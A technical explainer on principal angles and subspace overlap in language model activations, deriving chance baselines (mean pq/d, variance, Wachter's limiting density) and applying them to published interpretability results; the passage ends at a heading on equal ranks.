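# Chance overlap between random subspaces, and how to test concept subspaces against it

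## What are principal angles, and why does chance overlap matter?

Principal angles describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other, extending the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. Statisticians and numerical analysts have used them for decades, and neural network researchers now use them to measure how much two concepts have in common. If the directions that carry one concept in a language model overlap with those that carry another, that is a hint that the model handles the two in a related way. But unrelated subspaces also overlap, and they overlap more the more dimensions they have.

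### Why a concept may need several directions

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and rewrites that list at every layer. The list at a given layer has a fixed length d, the width of the model, which is 768 in GPT2-small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each list is a point in a d-dimensional real vector space called activation space.

Some concepts can be represented by a single direction in this space, where moving along it means more or less of the concept, but others need several dimensions. If the days of the week were placed on a line, Sunday would end up far from Monday. A circle keeps all neighbouring days next to each other, but it needs two coordinates. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also proposed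 treating several dimensions as one feature when no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that vary independently, or into two parts that are never active at once. Latitude and longitude could fail this test, because they may vary independently and would then be two one-dimensional features.

Later work disputes what the weekday circle does. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B works out which day comes three days after Friday, and found that it adds the numbers in base 10 and only then converts the sum to a day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for inputs that land between two days on the circle. They found few or none among clock times, hedged dates and ordinary web text, so the days behave like seven separate states. Neither result means that a single direction can represent the days,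 because seven states arranged in a ring still need a plane.

Multiple-choice questions give a simpler example. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option out of four from the model's activation. The probe has one weight vector per option and scores each option by the inner product of that vector with the activation. The four vectors span what they call the knowledge subspace. (Three directions would be enough, because only the differences between scores determine the answer.) The weight vectors of a second probe, trained to predict the option the model picks, span a prediction subspace. Whether the model acts on what it encodes then depends partly on how the two subspaces are oriented relative to each other.

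A subspace can also come from principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of largest variance, as in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026). Feucht and colleagues instead trained a subspace so that replacing the part of one prompt's activation inside it with the same part from another prompt changed the answer as predicted. They tried up to eight dimensions for weekdays, and the largest size usually worked best, even though the circle fits in two. The dimension of a concept subspace is therefore to a good extent the researcher's choice, and chance overlap depends on that dimension.

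### Subspaces, bases and projectors

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat through the origin, so sums and multiples of its vectors stay inside it. We call its dimension its rank. We write p and q for the ranks of two subspaces, with p ≤ q, and k when the ranks are equal. An orthonormal basis is a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. If these vectors are the columns of a d × p matrix U, then $U^\top U = I$.

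A subspace has infinitely many orthonormal bases but only one projector, the matrix that sends every vector to the nearest point of the subspace. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis, the projector is $P = UU^\top$. Rotating the basis within the subspace replaces $U$ with $UR$, where $RR^\top = I$, so $P$ stays the same. The trace of the projector, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals its rank. Probe weights are rarely perpendicular or of length one, but for any matrix $W$ with linearly independent columns, the projector onto their span is $W(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top$.

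### Principal angles, twice over

Call the subspaces A and B. Take a unit vector from each, and choose the two so that the angle between them is as small as possible. This is the first principal angle. Now choose another pair in the same way, with each new vector perpendicular to the ones already taken from its own subspace, and go on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. The result is p angles between 0° and 90°, in increasing order:

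$$\cos\theta_i = \max_{u\in A,\; v\in B} u^\top v, \qquad \|u\|=\|v\|=1,\quad u\perp u_1,\dots,u_{i-1},\quad v\perp v_1,\dots,v_{i-1}.$$

In practice, the principal angles are computed from a singular value decomposition rather than by this search. Let U and V be orthonormal bases of A and B. Every unit vector in A is Ux for some unit vector x, every unit vector in B is Vy for some unit vector y, and their inner product is $x^\top(U^\top V)y$. The largest value this can take is the largest singular value of the p × q matrix $U^\top V$, and the later rounds of the search give the remaining singular values in order. So the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) gives both definitions and notes that the angles stay the same if the two subspaces are swapped or the whole space is rotated. The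 analysis of random subspaces relies mainly on the invariance under rotation.

Two planes in three dimensions are small enough to do by hand. Let A be the floor, with basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Let B be a plane that meets the floor along the first axis and rises from it at 60°, with basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, ½, √3/2). The four inner products give

$$U^\top V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix},$$

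so the cosines are 1 and ½ and the principal angles are 0° and 60°. The 60° is the angle anyone would have named. The 0° is there because the planes share a line, and they had no choice about that: two different planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always meet in one. In general at least p + q − d of the angles are zero whenever that number is positive. Even a wall and a floor have a first principal angle of zero, which is a small warning about reading a shared direction as a relationship.

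Camille Jordan introduced principal angles in 1875. Harold Hotelling arrived at the same quantities in statistics in 1936, as canonical correlations between two sets of variables. In 1973, Åke Björck and Gene Golub showed how to compute the angles reliably by orthonormalising both bases and then taking singular values.

### From p angles to one number

A list of 64 angles is awkward to report, and most researchers reduce it. The total overlap is the sum of the squared cosines, and it has two other forms:

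$$\sum_{i=1}^{p}\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; \|U^\top V\|_F^2 \;=\; \operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B).$$

The middle expression is the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$, which for any matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. The right-hand expression is the trace of $UU^\top VV^\top$. Moving the first $U$ to the end doesn't change the trace, and gives the trace of $U^\top V$ times its own transpose, which is the same sum of squares. The total overlap can therefore be computed without a singular value decomposition. In the example with the two planes, it is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. If we had chosen a basis of B halfway between the old basis vectors, the four entries would have been about 0.71, 0.71, 0.35 and −0.35, and their squares would still add up to 1.25.

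Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use this quantity to compare attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. They illustrate its scale with a toy case in which both subspaces are spanned by vectors from the same orthonormal basis. The total overlap is then the number of basis vectors they share.

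The projectors also determine the individual angles. Aubrun (2021) shows in *Principal Angles between Random Subspaces and Polynomials in Two Free Projections* that the eigenvalues of $P_A P_B P_A$ are the squared cosines of these angles, padded with zeros. Anything computed from the principal angles therefore depends only on the two subspaces, not on the bases the software returns.

Dividing the total overlap by the smaller rank p gives the normalised overlap, which runs from 0 (every direction of A is perpendicular to all of B) to 1 (A lies inside B). It is the average share of a random unit vector's squared length that remains when the vector is drawn from A and projected onto B. The normalised overlap is 0.625 for the two planes and 0.5 for the wall and the floor. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* uses this measure to compare behaviours of language models, and *Keep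 It CALM* (2026), a study of text-to-image generation, uses it for subspaces of equal rank. Yamagiwa and colleagues list a variant that takes the square root, which turns an overlap of 0.02 into 0.14, so numbers from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

Reducing the overlap to one number also discards the individual principal angles. Two rank-4 subspaces with a normalised overlap of 0.25 may share one direction exactly and be perpendicular in the other three, or they may share no direction and have all four angles at 60°.

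### Is 0.02 a lot?

The overlap between two concept subspaces can't be interpreted without knowing how much unrelated subspaces of the same rank usually overlap in the same space. Suppose two subspaces of rank 64, in an activation space of 4,096 dimensions, have a normalised overlap of 0.02. This could mean that the model keeps the two concepts apart, since the maximum overlap is 1. It could also be a sign of shared structure, if subspaces this small would otherwise barely overlap in so many dimensions. The matrix $U^\top V$ has 64 × 64 entries, hardly any of them exactly zero, so their squares have a positive sum even when the subspaces are unrelated.

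Published principal angles are also hard to interpret without a chance baseline. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two 10-dimensional subspaces, one for "gold calibration" (roughly, how likely the model's answer is to be right) and one for the confidence the model states. The mean principal angle ranges from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers. Random pairs of the same rank gave 79.1°, so angles this large aren't evidence that the model keeps the two subspaces nearly independent by design. Park and colleagues found mean angles of 60° to 80° between their knowledge and prediction subspaces in the middle layers, against a random baseline of about 88.7°. An angle of 79° is therefore about what chance produces in the first study, but almost 10° below the chance baseline in the second. The baselines differ because the angle expected by chance depends on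 both the ranks of the subspaces and the dimension of the space.

It is especially easy to read too much into an angle near 90°. Gupta and colleagues report an angle of 88° between the main axis for clock time and the weekday plane, as part of their case that the model stores the two separately. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random line would usually be at least that close to perpendicular to the plane. Their experiments that alter the activations and check how the predicted hour changes are stronger evidence than the angle.

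To compare an angle with chance, we need the spread across random pairs as well as the average. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* reports a random baseline of 79.1° ± 0.8° and concludes that the two subspaces have "negligible shared structure". That may be right about the size of the overlap, but the lowest layer, at 76.0°, is well outside the baseline's spread, so the subspaces there overlap somewhat more than we would expect from uniformly random ones.

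Interpreting an observed overlap requires the null distribution, which gives the values a statistic can take, and their probabilities, when the relationship being tested for is absent. An overlap far above most of these values suggests that the subspaces share directions, and one far below most of them suggests that something keeps the subspaces apart. An overlap near the middle gives no evidence either way.

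### Drawing a subspace at random

We have to define "absent" concretely before we can compute with it. The simplest choice is to let both subspaces be uniformly random and independent of each other. A uniformly random subspace is drawn from the distribution that favours no orientation, meaning that rotating the space leaves all probabilities unchanged. For each rank there is exactly one such distribution, called the Haar distribution.

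Since rotations do not change principal angles, we can hold either subspace fixed and randomise only the other. Absil, Edelman and Koev (2005) do this in their derivation in *On the largest principal angle between random subspaces*. The null distribution depends only on p, q and d, so it is the same for weekdays as for answer options if those values match.

Sampling takes very little code. Fill a d × p matrix with independent standard Gaussian numbers; its columns span a uniformly random subspace, because the Gaussian density of a vector depends on its length and not on its direction. A QR decomposition, which factors the matrix into orthonormal columns Q and a triangular matrix R, then gives an orthonormal basis of the same span. In Python, with NumPy imported as `np`:

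```
U, _ = np.linalg.qr(np.random.randn(d, p))
V, _ = np.linalg.qr(np.random.randn(d, q))
overlap = np.sum((U.T @ V)**2) / min(p, q)
```

Repeating this about a thousand times, with the ranks and width of the real measurement, approximates the null distribution. Random subspaces with the same ranks as the real ones are called rank-matched, and a comparison without rank matching is uninformative. QR routines differ in the signs they give the columns of Q, but this does not affect the result because flipping the sign of a basis vector does not change the span. Absil and colleagues used the same Gaussian construction to check their formula for the largest angle. Their histogram from 100,000 random three-dimensional subspaces of a seven-dimensional space closely matched the formula's curve.

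Real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, so a uniformly random subspace is only the simplest comparison, and often a lenient one. But much of its behaviour is known exactly, so we can calculate the average overlap without sampling.

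## How much do two random subspaces overlap on average?

Two independent, uniformly random subspaces of ranks p and q in a space of width d have an expected total overlap of pq/d. This formula is exact for every rank and width, and its proof uses little more than the rotation invariance of the Haar distribution.

### The average projector

Let A be uniformly random with rank p, and hold B fixed with rank q. The total overlap $\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B)$ is linear in $P_A$, so its average depends on A only through the average projector $E[P_A]$. Rotating A by an orthogonal matrix R turns $P_A$ into $R P_A R^\top$. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of A, so it can't change the average either:

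$$R\,E[P_A]\,R^\top = E[P_A]\quad\text{for every rotation } R.$$

Only multiples of the identity have this property among symmetric matrices. To see why, take an eigenvector of $E[P_A]$ and rotate it. The result is still an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, and some rotation carries it to any direction we like, so every direction has the same eigenvalue c. Every $P_A$ has trace p, and cI has trace cd. Hence c = p/d, and

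$$E[P_A]=\frac{p}{d}\,I,\qquad E\big[\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B)\big]=\frac{p}{d}\operatorname{tr}(P_B)=\frac{pq}{d}.$$

Two planes in three dimensions provide an easy check of the formula, which gives 4/3. The planes always share a line, which contributes 1. The other squared cosine is that of the angle between their perpendiculars, and it averages 1/3 for random directions in three dimensions. The floor and the plane at 60° to it have a total overlap of 1.25, slightly less than the average for two random planes, even though they share a line.

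This argument treats B as fixed, so the average is also pq/d when B is a concept subspace, such as the span of a probe's weights, provided we draw A independently of B.

*Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) measured the overlap between attention heads in GPT-2 small before and after training. Each head's query weights, which help determine where the head gets its information, span a subspace of rank 64 in a 768-dimensional space. Before training, the normalised overlap between heads in the same layer averaged 0.083, which is the chance value of 64/768. Correct code should give this result, because the initial weights are independent Gaussians and therefore span uniformly random subspaces. After training, the average was 0.188, and all 12 layers were above chance.

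### Why chance overlap grows with rank

We can also get pq/d by counting. The matrix $U^\top V$ has pq entries, each the inner product of one basis vector of A with one of B. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The squared inner product of a random unit vector with any fixed unit vector therefore averages 1/d. Summing the pq squared entries gives an average of pq/d. The entries aren't quite independent, because the vectors in each basis are perpendicular to each other, but the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even without independence.

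When both subspaces have rank k, there are k² pairs of basis vectors, so the chance total overlap is k²/d. Dividing by k gives a chance normalised overlap of k/d. The values for an activation space of 4,096 dimensions are as follows.

| Rank k | Pairs of basis vectors | Mean total overlap | Mean normalised overlap | Standard deviation of normalised overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 | 0.000345 |
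| 4 | 16 | 0.0039 | 0.00098 | 0.000345 |
| 16 | 256 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.000344 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 1 | 0.0156 | 0.000340 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.000324 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 256 | 0.25 | 0.000259 |

Doubling the rank quadruples the number of pairs, so the total overlap quadruples and the normalised overlap doubles. At rank 64 the total reaches 1. Two subspaces that share one direction exactly and are otherwise perpendicular would also have a total of 1, but two random subspaces of this rank almost surely share no direction at all. Their overlap consists of 4,096 inner products with a typical size of 1/64, each negligible on its own. (How the total divides among the individual principal angles is a separate matter.)

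For a given rank, chance overlap falls as the model gets wider. At rank 64, it averages 0.0156 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.083 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

When overlap is averaged over several ranks, each rank has its own chance level. *Keep It CALM* reports overlaps between categories of words in a text encoder with 768 dimensions, averaged over ranks from 4 to 12. Over that range the chance level triples, from 0.005 to 0.016. The overlap was 0.028 between categories of unsafe content, 0.021 between unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 between groups of dog breeds. All three exceed the chance level at even the highest rank. The paper concludes that unsafe categories share little compact structure because their overlap is similar to that of the unrelated harmless categories, which are a better comparison here than random subspaces.

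### Unequal ranks and other denominators

If the ranks differ, dividing pq/d by the smaller rank p leaves q/d, so the chance normalised overlap is max(p, q)/d. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) states the same result. The smaller rank drops out because the normalised overlap is an average over the directions of A, and each direction has on average q/d of its squared length in B, regardless of p.

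So the larger subspace sets the chance level. In 4,096 dimensions, a single direction and a subspace of rank 1,024 have a chance overlap of 0.25, the same as two subspaces of rank 1,024. If a researcher keeps the smaller subspace fixed and increases the larger one from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, the overlap will rise from about 0.016 to about 0.25 even if the two are unrelated.

Not everyone divides by the smaller rank. The next table shows the average overlap expected by chance under several conventions, for p = 16, q = 64 and d = 4,096.

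| Reported quantity | Chance level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total overlap | pq/d | 0.25 |
| Total overlap divided by the smaller rank | q/d | 0.0156 |
| Total overlap divided by the larger rank | p/d | 0.0039 |
| Total overlap divided by √(pq) | √(pq)/d | 0.0078 |
| Square root of normalised overlap | about √(q/d) | 0.125 |
| Squared distance between the projectors | p + q − 2pq/d | 79.5 |

The same pair of random subspaces can thus score 0.0039 or 0.125, and a paper could report either number as "subspace overlap". If the total is divided by the larger rank or by √(pq), a small subspace lying entirely inside a larger one scores less than 1. The last row uses an identity from Xiao and colleagues. The squared Frobenius distance between two projectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, equals p + q minus twice the total overlap. Random subspaces have an average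 squared distance of 79.5 out of a possible 80, so a value that high is not evidence that two subspaces are more separated than chance.

Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*, use the square root. They compared the subspaces of activations from correct and incorrect reasoning, separately in the roughly 5% of coordinates with unusually large average activations and in the rest. The overlap was nearly complete in the small group and lower in the other. Here d is the number of coordinates in the group, not the width of the model, so for equal ranks the chance level is about √19, or 4.4, times as high in the small group. Random subspaces would therefore also show some of the gap between the groups.

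### The spread around the average

Whether 0.02 is far from 0.0156 depends on how much the overlap varies from one random pair to the next. The variance of the total overlap is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\operatorname{tr}(P_A P_B)\big]=\frac{2pq(d-p)(d-q)}{d^2(d-1)(d+2)}.$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues derive this formula for equal ranks from the average products of the entries of random orthogonal matrices. For unequal ranks, a shorter derivation treats matrices as vectors. *Conditional Gaussian Limits and Character Laws for Randomized Symmetric-Group Representations* (2026) uses this approach for general matrices under random rotations, splitting a matrix into a multiple of the identity, a symmetric part with trace zero and a skew-symmetric part. Projectors are symmetric, so their skew-symmetric part is zero.

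Start by subtracting the averages. Let $A_0 = P_A - \tfrac{p}{d}I$ and $B_0 = P_B - \tfrac{q}{d}I$. Both have trace zero, and multiplying out gives

$$\operatorname{tr}(A_0B_0)=\operatorname{tr}(P_AP_B)-\frac{pq}{d}.$$

The variance is therefore the average of $\operatorname{tr}(A_0B_0)^2$. For symmetric matrices, $\operatorname{tr}(A_0B_0)$ is just the sum of the products of matching entries, so it behaves like the inner product of two vectors. In this sense $A_0$ has squared length $p - p^2/d = p(d-p)/d$, and $B_0$ has squared length $q(d-q)/d$. Symmetric matrices have d(d+1)/2 free entries, and the condition on the trace removes one, so both "vectors" live in a space of dimension

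$$N=\frac{d(d+1)}{2}-1=\frac{(d-1)(d+2)}{2}.$$

What remains is to show that $A_0$ has the same mean square along every direction of this space. Rotate the coordinates until $B_0$ is diagonal, with entries $b_1,\dots,b_d$ that add up to zero, and call the diagonal entries of $A_0$ $a_1,\dots,a_d$. The inner product is then $\sum_i a_ib_i$. By symmetry every $a_i^2$ has the same average s, and every product $a_ia_j$ with i ≠ j has the same average t. So

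$$E\Big[\Big(\sum_i a_ib_i\Big)^2\Big]=s\sum_i b_i^2+t\sum_{i\neq j}b_ib_j=(s-t)\sum_i b_i^2,$$

where the last step uses the fact that the $b_i$ add up to zero. The result depends on the length of $B_0$ but not on its direction. Along N perpendicular unit directions, the squared components of $A_0$ add up to its squared length, and they all have the same average, so each averages 1/N of it. The variance is then

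$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{p(d-p)}{d}\cdot\frac{q(d-q)}{d},$$

which is the formula above.

We can check our formulas against cases with known answers. For two random lines, the total overlap is a single squared cosine, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters ½ and (d−1)/2, as Delisle and Tan note for random unit directions. Its mean, 1/d, and variance, 2(d−1)/(d²(d+2)), match our formulas with p = q = 1. If p = d, then A is the whole space, so the total overlap is always q, and our variance formula correctly gives zero.

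For equal ranks well below d, the standard deviation of the normalised overlap is close to √2/d, so the last column of the first table barely changes. The average overlap rises 256-fold between rank 1 and rank 256. The standard deviation is therefore larger than the average at rank 1, but only about 2% of the average at rank 64.

The total overlap between uniformly random subspaces varies little because it combines thousands of small inner products. For comparison, suppose we form each subspace from 64 coordinate axes picked at random out of 4,096. The total overlap is then the number of axes that both subspaces contain. Its average is still 1, but its standard deviation is 0.98, because the count is usually 0, 1 or 2. For uniformly random subspaces, the standard deviation is only 0.022, and the variance is smaller by a factor of (d+2)/2.

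### The case of rank 64

The two concept subspaces in our earlier example have rank 64 in 4,096 dimensions and a normalised overlap of 0.02. Uniformly random subspaces of the same rank overlap by 0.0156 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.00034. The observed overlap is about 13 standard deviations higher, so chance would practically never produce it. But the concept subspaces are still nearly perpendicular, since their total overlap is only 1.28 out of a maximum of 64, compared with an average of 1 for random subspaces.

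The same overlap can be weaker evidence when one of the ranks is small. For a single direction and a subspace of rank 64, the chance overlap is again 0.0156, but the standard deviation is 0.0027, eight times as large, because there is only one direction to average over. An overlap of 0.02 is then an unremarkable 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Matching the larger rank gives the right average, but the standard deviation depends on both ranks.

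The excess of thirteen standard deviations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the calculation assumes that unrelated subspaces may point anywhere in the 4,096 dimensions. If both had to lie in the same 3,200 dimensions, and were otherwise random, the chance level would be 64/3,200, which is exactly 0.02. A fairly modest restriction on where activations can go would therefore explain the entire excess, even if the two concepts were unrelated.

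### Correcting for chance

Raw overlaps aren't comparable between models or ranks when their chance levels differ. A simple remedy is the chance-corrected overlap,

$$\frac{\text{observed}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}},$$

where both terms are normalised overlaps. It is 0 at the chance average and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. It can also be negative: for the floor and the plane at 60° it is −0.125. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of how well two raters agree, has the same form. The motivation is also similar. If a share f of A's directions lay inside B and the rest pointed at random, the normalised overlap would be roughly f + (1 − f) × chance, and the correction would return f.

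Delisle and Tan, for example, studied sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In the middle layers of the models they examined, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component, and autoencoders trained from different random seeds build that component from different features. For each model, they collected the features that align most strongly with the component and compared the span of these features in one run with the corresponding spans in four other runs. The last column of the table shows their figures after the correction.

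| Model | Width | Rank in first run | Normalised overlap | Chance | Chance-corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 318 | 0.761 | 0.686 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 486 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 455 | 0.683 | 0.592 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 935 | 0.601 | 0.311 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 713 | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 585 | 0.548 | 0.272 | 0.38 |
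| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 352 | 0.457 | 0.117 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 141 | 0.358 | 0.041 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 114 | 0.274 | 0.029 | 0.25 |

GPT-2's raw overlap of 0.683 is much higher than Pythia-6.9B's 0.274, largely because GPT-2's subspaces fill more than half of the activation space. Two subspaces of rank 455 in 768 dimensions must share at least 142 dimensions, so their normalised overlap can't fall below 0.31, and the average for random subspaces is 0.592. After correcting for chance, GPT-2's overlap is 0.22 and Pythia-6.9B's is 0.25. That reverses their order, though with only four comparisons per model I wouldn't give much weight to a gap of 0.03. I give more weight to the change across the whole table, where the three models with the highest raw overlaps, which are also the three narrowest, have the three lowest corrected overlaps.

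The Llama-3.1-8B row shows why the larger rank matters. Its first run has rank 935, which would give a chance level of 935/4,096, or 0.228. The correct value is 0.311 because some other runs produced larger subspaces. Using only the first run's rank would have raised the corrected overlap from 0.42 to 0.48.

These ranks depend on a cutoff. Delisle and Tan selected features whose squared cosine with the first principal component was more than five times the median. About 13% of random directions would meet this cutoff. About 15% of the active features in GPT-2 met it, but only about 1% of those in Pythia-6.9B did. The correction removes the effect of rank on the chance level, but it can't make these two selections equivalent.

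The ratio of overlap to chance can give a different picture from the corrected overlap. GPT-2's overlap is 1.15 times chance and Pythia-6.9B's is 9.4 times chance, but GPT-2's ratio could not exceed 1.7 because its chance level is 0.592. The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of two models, as it does for the attention heads that Xiao and colleagues measured. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap was 0.100 against a chance level of 0.031, a ratio of 3.2, compared with 2.3 for the trained GPT-2 small. The corrected overlaps are 0.07 for Llama and 0.11 for GPT-2. The ratio is how many times larger the overlap is than chance, while the corrected overlap is how far it gets from chance toward the maximum, as a fraction of that distance. Converting one to the other requires the chance level.

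Random subspaces would not produce the excess in the autoencoder comparison. The observed overlaps exceed chance by 0.09 for GPT-2 and 0.25 for Pythia-6.9B, while the standard deviation for a single pair is below 0.001 for both. The selection rule doesn't explain the excess either, at least not directly. All the chosen features lean towards the same component, but if both spans contained that component exactly and were otherwise random, the expected total overlap would rise by less than 1. The actual excess is about 41 for GPT-2 and 28 for Pythia-6.9B. A more plausible source is the training data, because all the runs for a given model learned from the same activations. These vary far more in some directions than in others, which a uniformly random baseline doesn't account for.

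## How large are the individual angles between random subspaces?

Two random subspaces of rank 64 in 4,096 dimensions have a total overlap of about 1, and each angle contributes only a small part of it. The largest of the 64 squared cosines is typically about 0.058. This corresponds to a cosine of 0.24 and a first principal angle of about 76°, which is easy to mistake for a relationship between the subspaces. Researchers who report an angle or a cosine instead of the overlap therefore need a separate chance level for it. These chance levels all follow from the joint distribution of the principal angles, which statisticians derived exactly in 1939.

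### Two Gaussian blocks

Absil and colleagues derive the distribution for equal ranks, and nearly the same argument works for unequal ones. We hold B fixed and choose coordinates so that the first q axes span it. We take A to be the span of the columns of a d × p matrix G of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and split G into its first q rows, X, and its remaining d − q rows, Y. Then $G^\top G = X^\top X + Y^\top Y$, and $G(G^\top G)^{-1/2}$ is an orthonormal basis of A.

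Taking inner products with the basis of B just picks out the first q rows. The cosines of the principal angles are therefore the singular values of $X(X^\top X+Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}$, and their squares are the eigenvalues of the p × p matrix

$$M=(X^\top X+Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}\,X^\top X\,(X^\top X+Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}.$$

If p = 1, M is a single number, the squared length of a Gaussian vector's projection onto B divided by the vector's total squared length. This ratio follows a Beta distribution with parameters q/2 and (d−q)/2. For larger p, M is the matrix version of the same ratio.

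Write $x_i=\cos^2\theta_i$. If p + q ≤ d, the joint density of the squared cosines is proportional to

$$\prod_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|\;\prod_{i=1}^{p}x_i^{(q-p-1)/2}\,(1-x_i)^{(d-p-q-1)/2}.$$

This is the Jacobi ensemble, also called the MANOVA ensemble because the same matrix M appears in the multivariate analysis of variance. Fisher, Girshick, Hsu, Mood and Roy all derived the density in the same year, according to Johnstone's *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008). *Canonical correlation analysis* (Bykhovskaya and Gorin, 2025) gives the density for general ranks, with its normalizing constant.

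The density of M is proportional to $\det(M)^{(q-p-1)/2}\det(I-M)^{(d-p-q-1)/2}$. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this density gives the factors with a single $x_i$. The factor $\prod|x_i-x_j|$ comes from the change of variables from the entries of M to its eigenvalues. It is zero when two squared cosines are equal and small when they are close, so squared cosines are unlikely to be very close together.

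A 2 × 2 symmetric matrix shows why. Its two eigenvalues differ by

$$\sqrt{(m_{11}-m_{22})^2+4m_{12}^2}.$$

This gap is smaller than ε only if both $m_{11}-m_{22}$ and $m_{12}$ are small. The probability of this is proportional to ε², so the density of the gap starts at zero and rises linearly. Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove the general case by rotating two eigenvectors by a small angle in the plane they span. This changes an off-diagonal entry of the matrix by the angle times the difference between the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, all these rotations give nearly the same matrix, so few matrices have such eigenvalues.

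The repulsion also explains why averages over the angles vary so little. At rank 256 in 4,096 dimensions, the normalised overlap varies about a twelfth as much as the mean of 256 independent squared cosines with the same individual spread would.

Written in terms of the angles, the density is proportional to

$$\prod_{i<j}|\cos^2\theta_i-\cos^2\theta_j|\;\prod_{i=1}^{p}\cos^{q-p}\theta_i\,\sin^{d-p-q}\theta_i.$$

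With p = q = 16 and d = 4,096, the second product is the product of the sines, each raised to the power 4,064. On its own, this factor would keep the angles within a degree or two of 90°. The repulsion between the angles spreads them out, so the smallest is about 7° below 90°.

The formula assumes that p + q ≤ d. When p + q > d, Collins's *Product of random projections, Jacobi ensembles and universality problems* replaces one subspace with its orthogonal complement, which turns each non-trivial squared cosine x into 1 − x. The remaining p + q − d angles are zero, as with two planes in three dimensions. The paper works with complex matrices, but the step is the same for real ones.

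### Where the angles lie in a large space

Suppose d is large and both ranks are fixed fractions of it. The logarithm of the joint density contains a repulsion term for every pair of squared cosines, and terms that push each squared cosine away from 0 and 1. Jiang (2009), in *Limit Theorems for Beta-Jacobi Ensembles*, notes the analogy with charged particles on a line that repel each other in an external field. The sums over pairs and over individual squared cosines both grow like d², so any arrangement visibly different from the most probable one becomes exponentially unlikely. The histogram of squared cosines from a single random pair of subspaces therefore approaches a fixed curve as d grows.

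Kenneth Wachter found this curve in 1980. To write it down, define two angles a and b by

$$\sin^2 a=\frac pd,\qquad \sin^2 b=\frac qd.$$

The limiting density of the squared cosines, for p ≤ q and p + q ≤ d, is

$$f(x)=\frac{d}{2\pi p}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{(x_+-x)(x-x_-)}}{x(1-x)},\qquad x_\pm=\sin^2(b\pm a),$$

for x between $x_-$ and $x_+$, and zero elsewhere. Collins and Aubrun both obtain it from free probability, a theory of random matrices that do not commute. They write the edges as

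$$\frac pd+\frac qd-\frac{2pq}{d^2}\pm2\sqrt{\frac pd\cdot\frac qd\Big(1-\frac pd\Big)\Big(1-\frac qd\Big)},$$

which the addition formula for the sine turns into the version above. Readers who look the density up in Johnstone should know that the constant there is printed upside down. For p = q = d/2, his curve has an area of π² instead of 1.

The sine form of the edges gives the angles directly. The largest cosine is close to sin(a + b) and the smallest is close to sin(b − a), so the principal angles run from about

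$$90^\circ-(a+b)\quad\text{to}\quad 90^\circ-(b-a).$$

A random direction in A has on average q/d of its squared length in B, so it makes an angle of about 90° − b with B. For the direction in A closest to B, this angle is smaller by a, and for the farthest direction it is larger by a. The shift a grows with the dimension of A.

If p = 16 and q = 1,024 in 4,096 dimensions, then a is 3.6°, b is 30°, and all sixteen principal angles lie roughly between 56° and 64°. Random subspaces of these ranks produce such angles every time, so a table of sixteen angles near 60° is not evidence of a consistent partial alignment, even though it might look like it.

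Bykhovskaya and Gorin plot the squared cosines from one simulation with ranks 100 and 150 in 500 dimensions. The edges of the distribution are 0.013 and 0.747, so the first principal angle is about 30° even though the subspaces are independent. They warn practitioners that high-dimensional data can have squared correlations well above zero without any dependence.

If p + q is larger than d, the same edge formula gives the range of the nonzero angles. For example, two random subspaces of rank 455 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions share 142 dimensions, and their other 313 angles run from about 11° to 90°.

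### Equal ranks and the quarter circle

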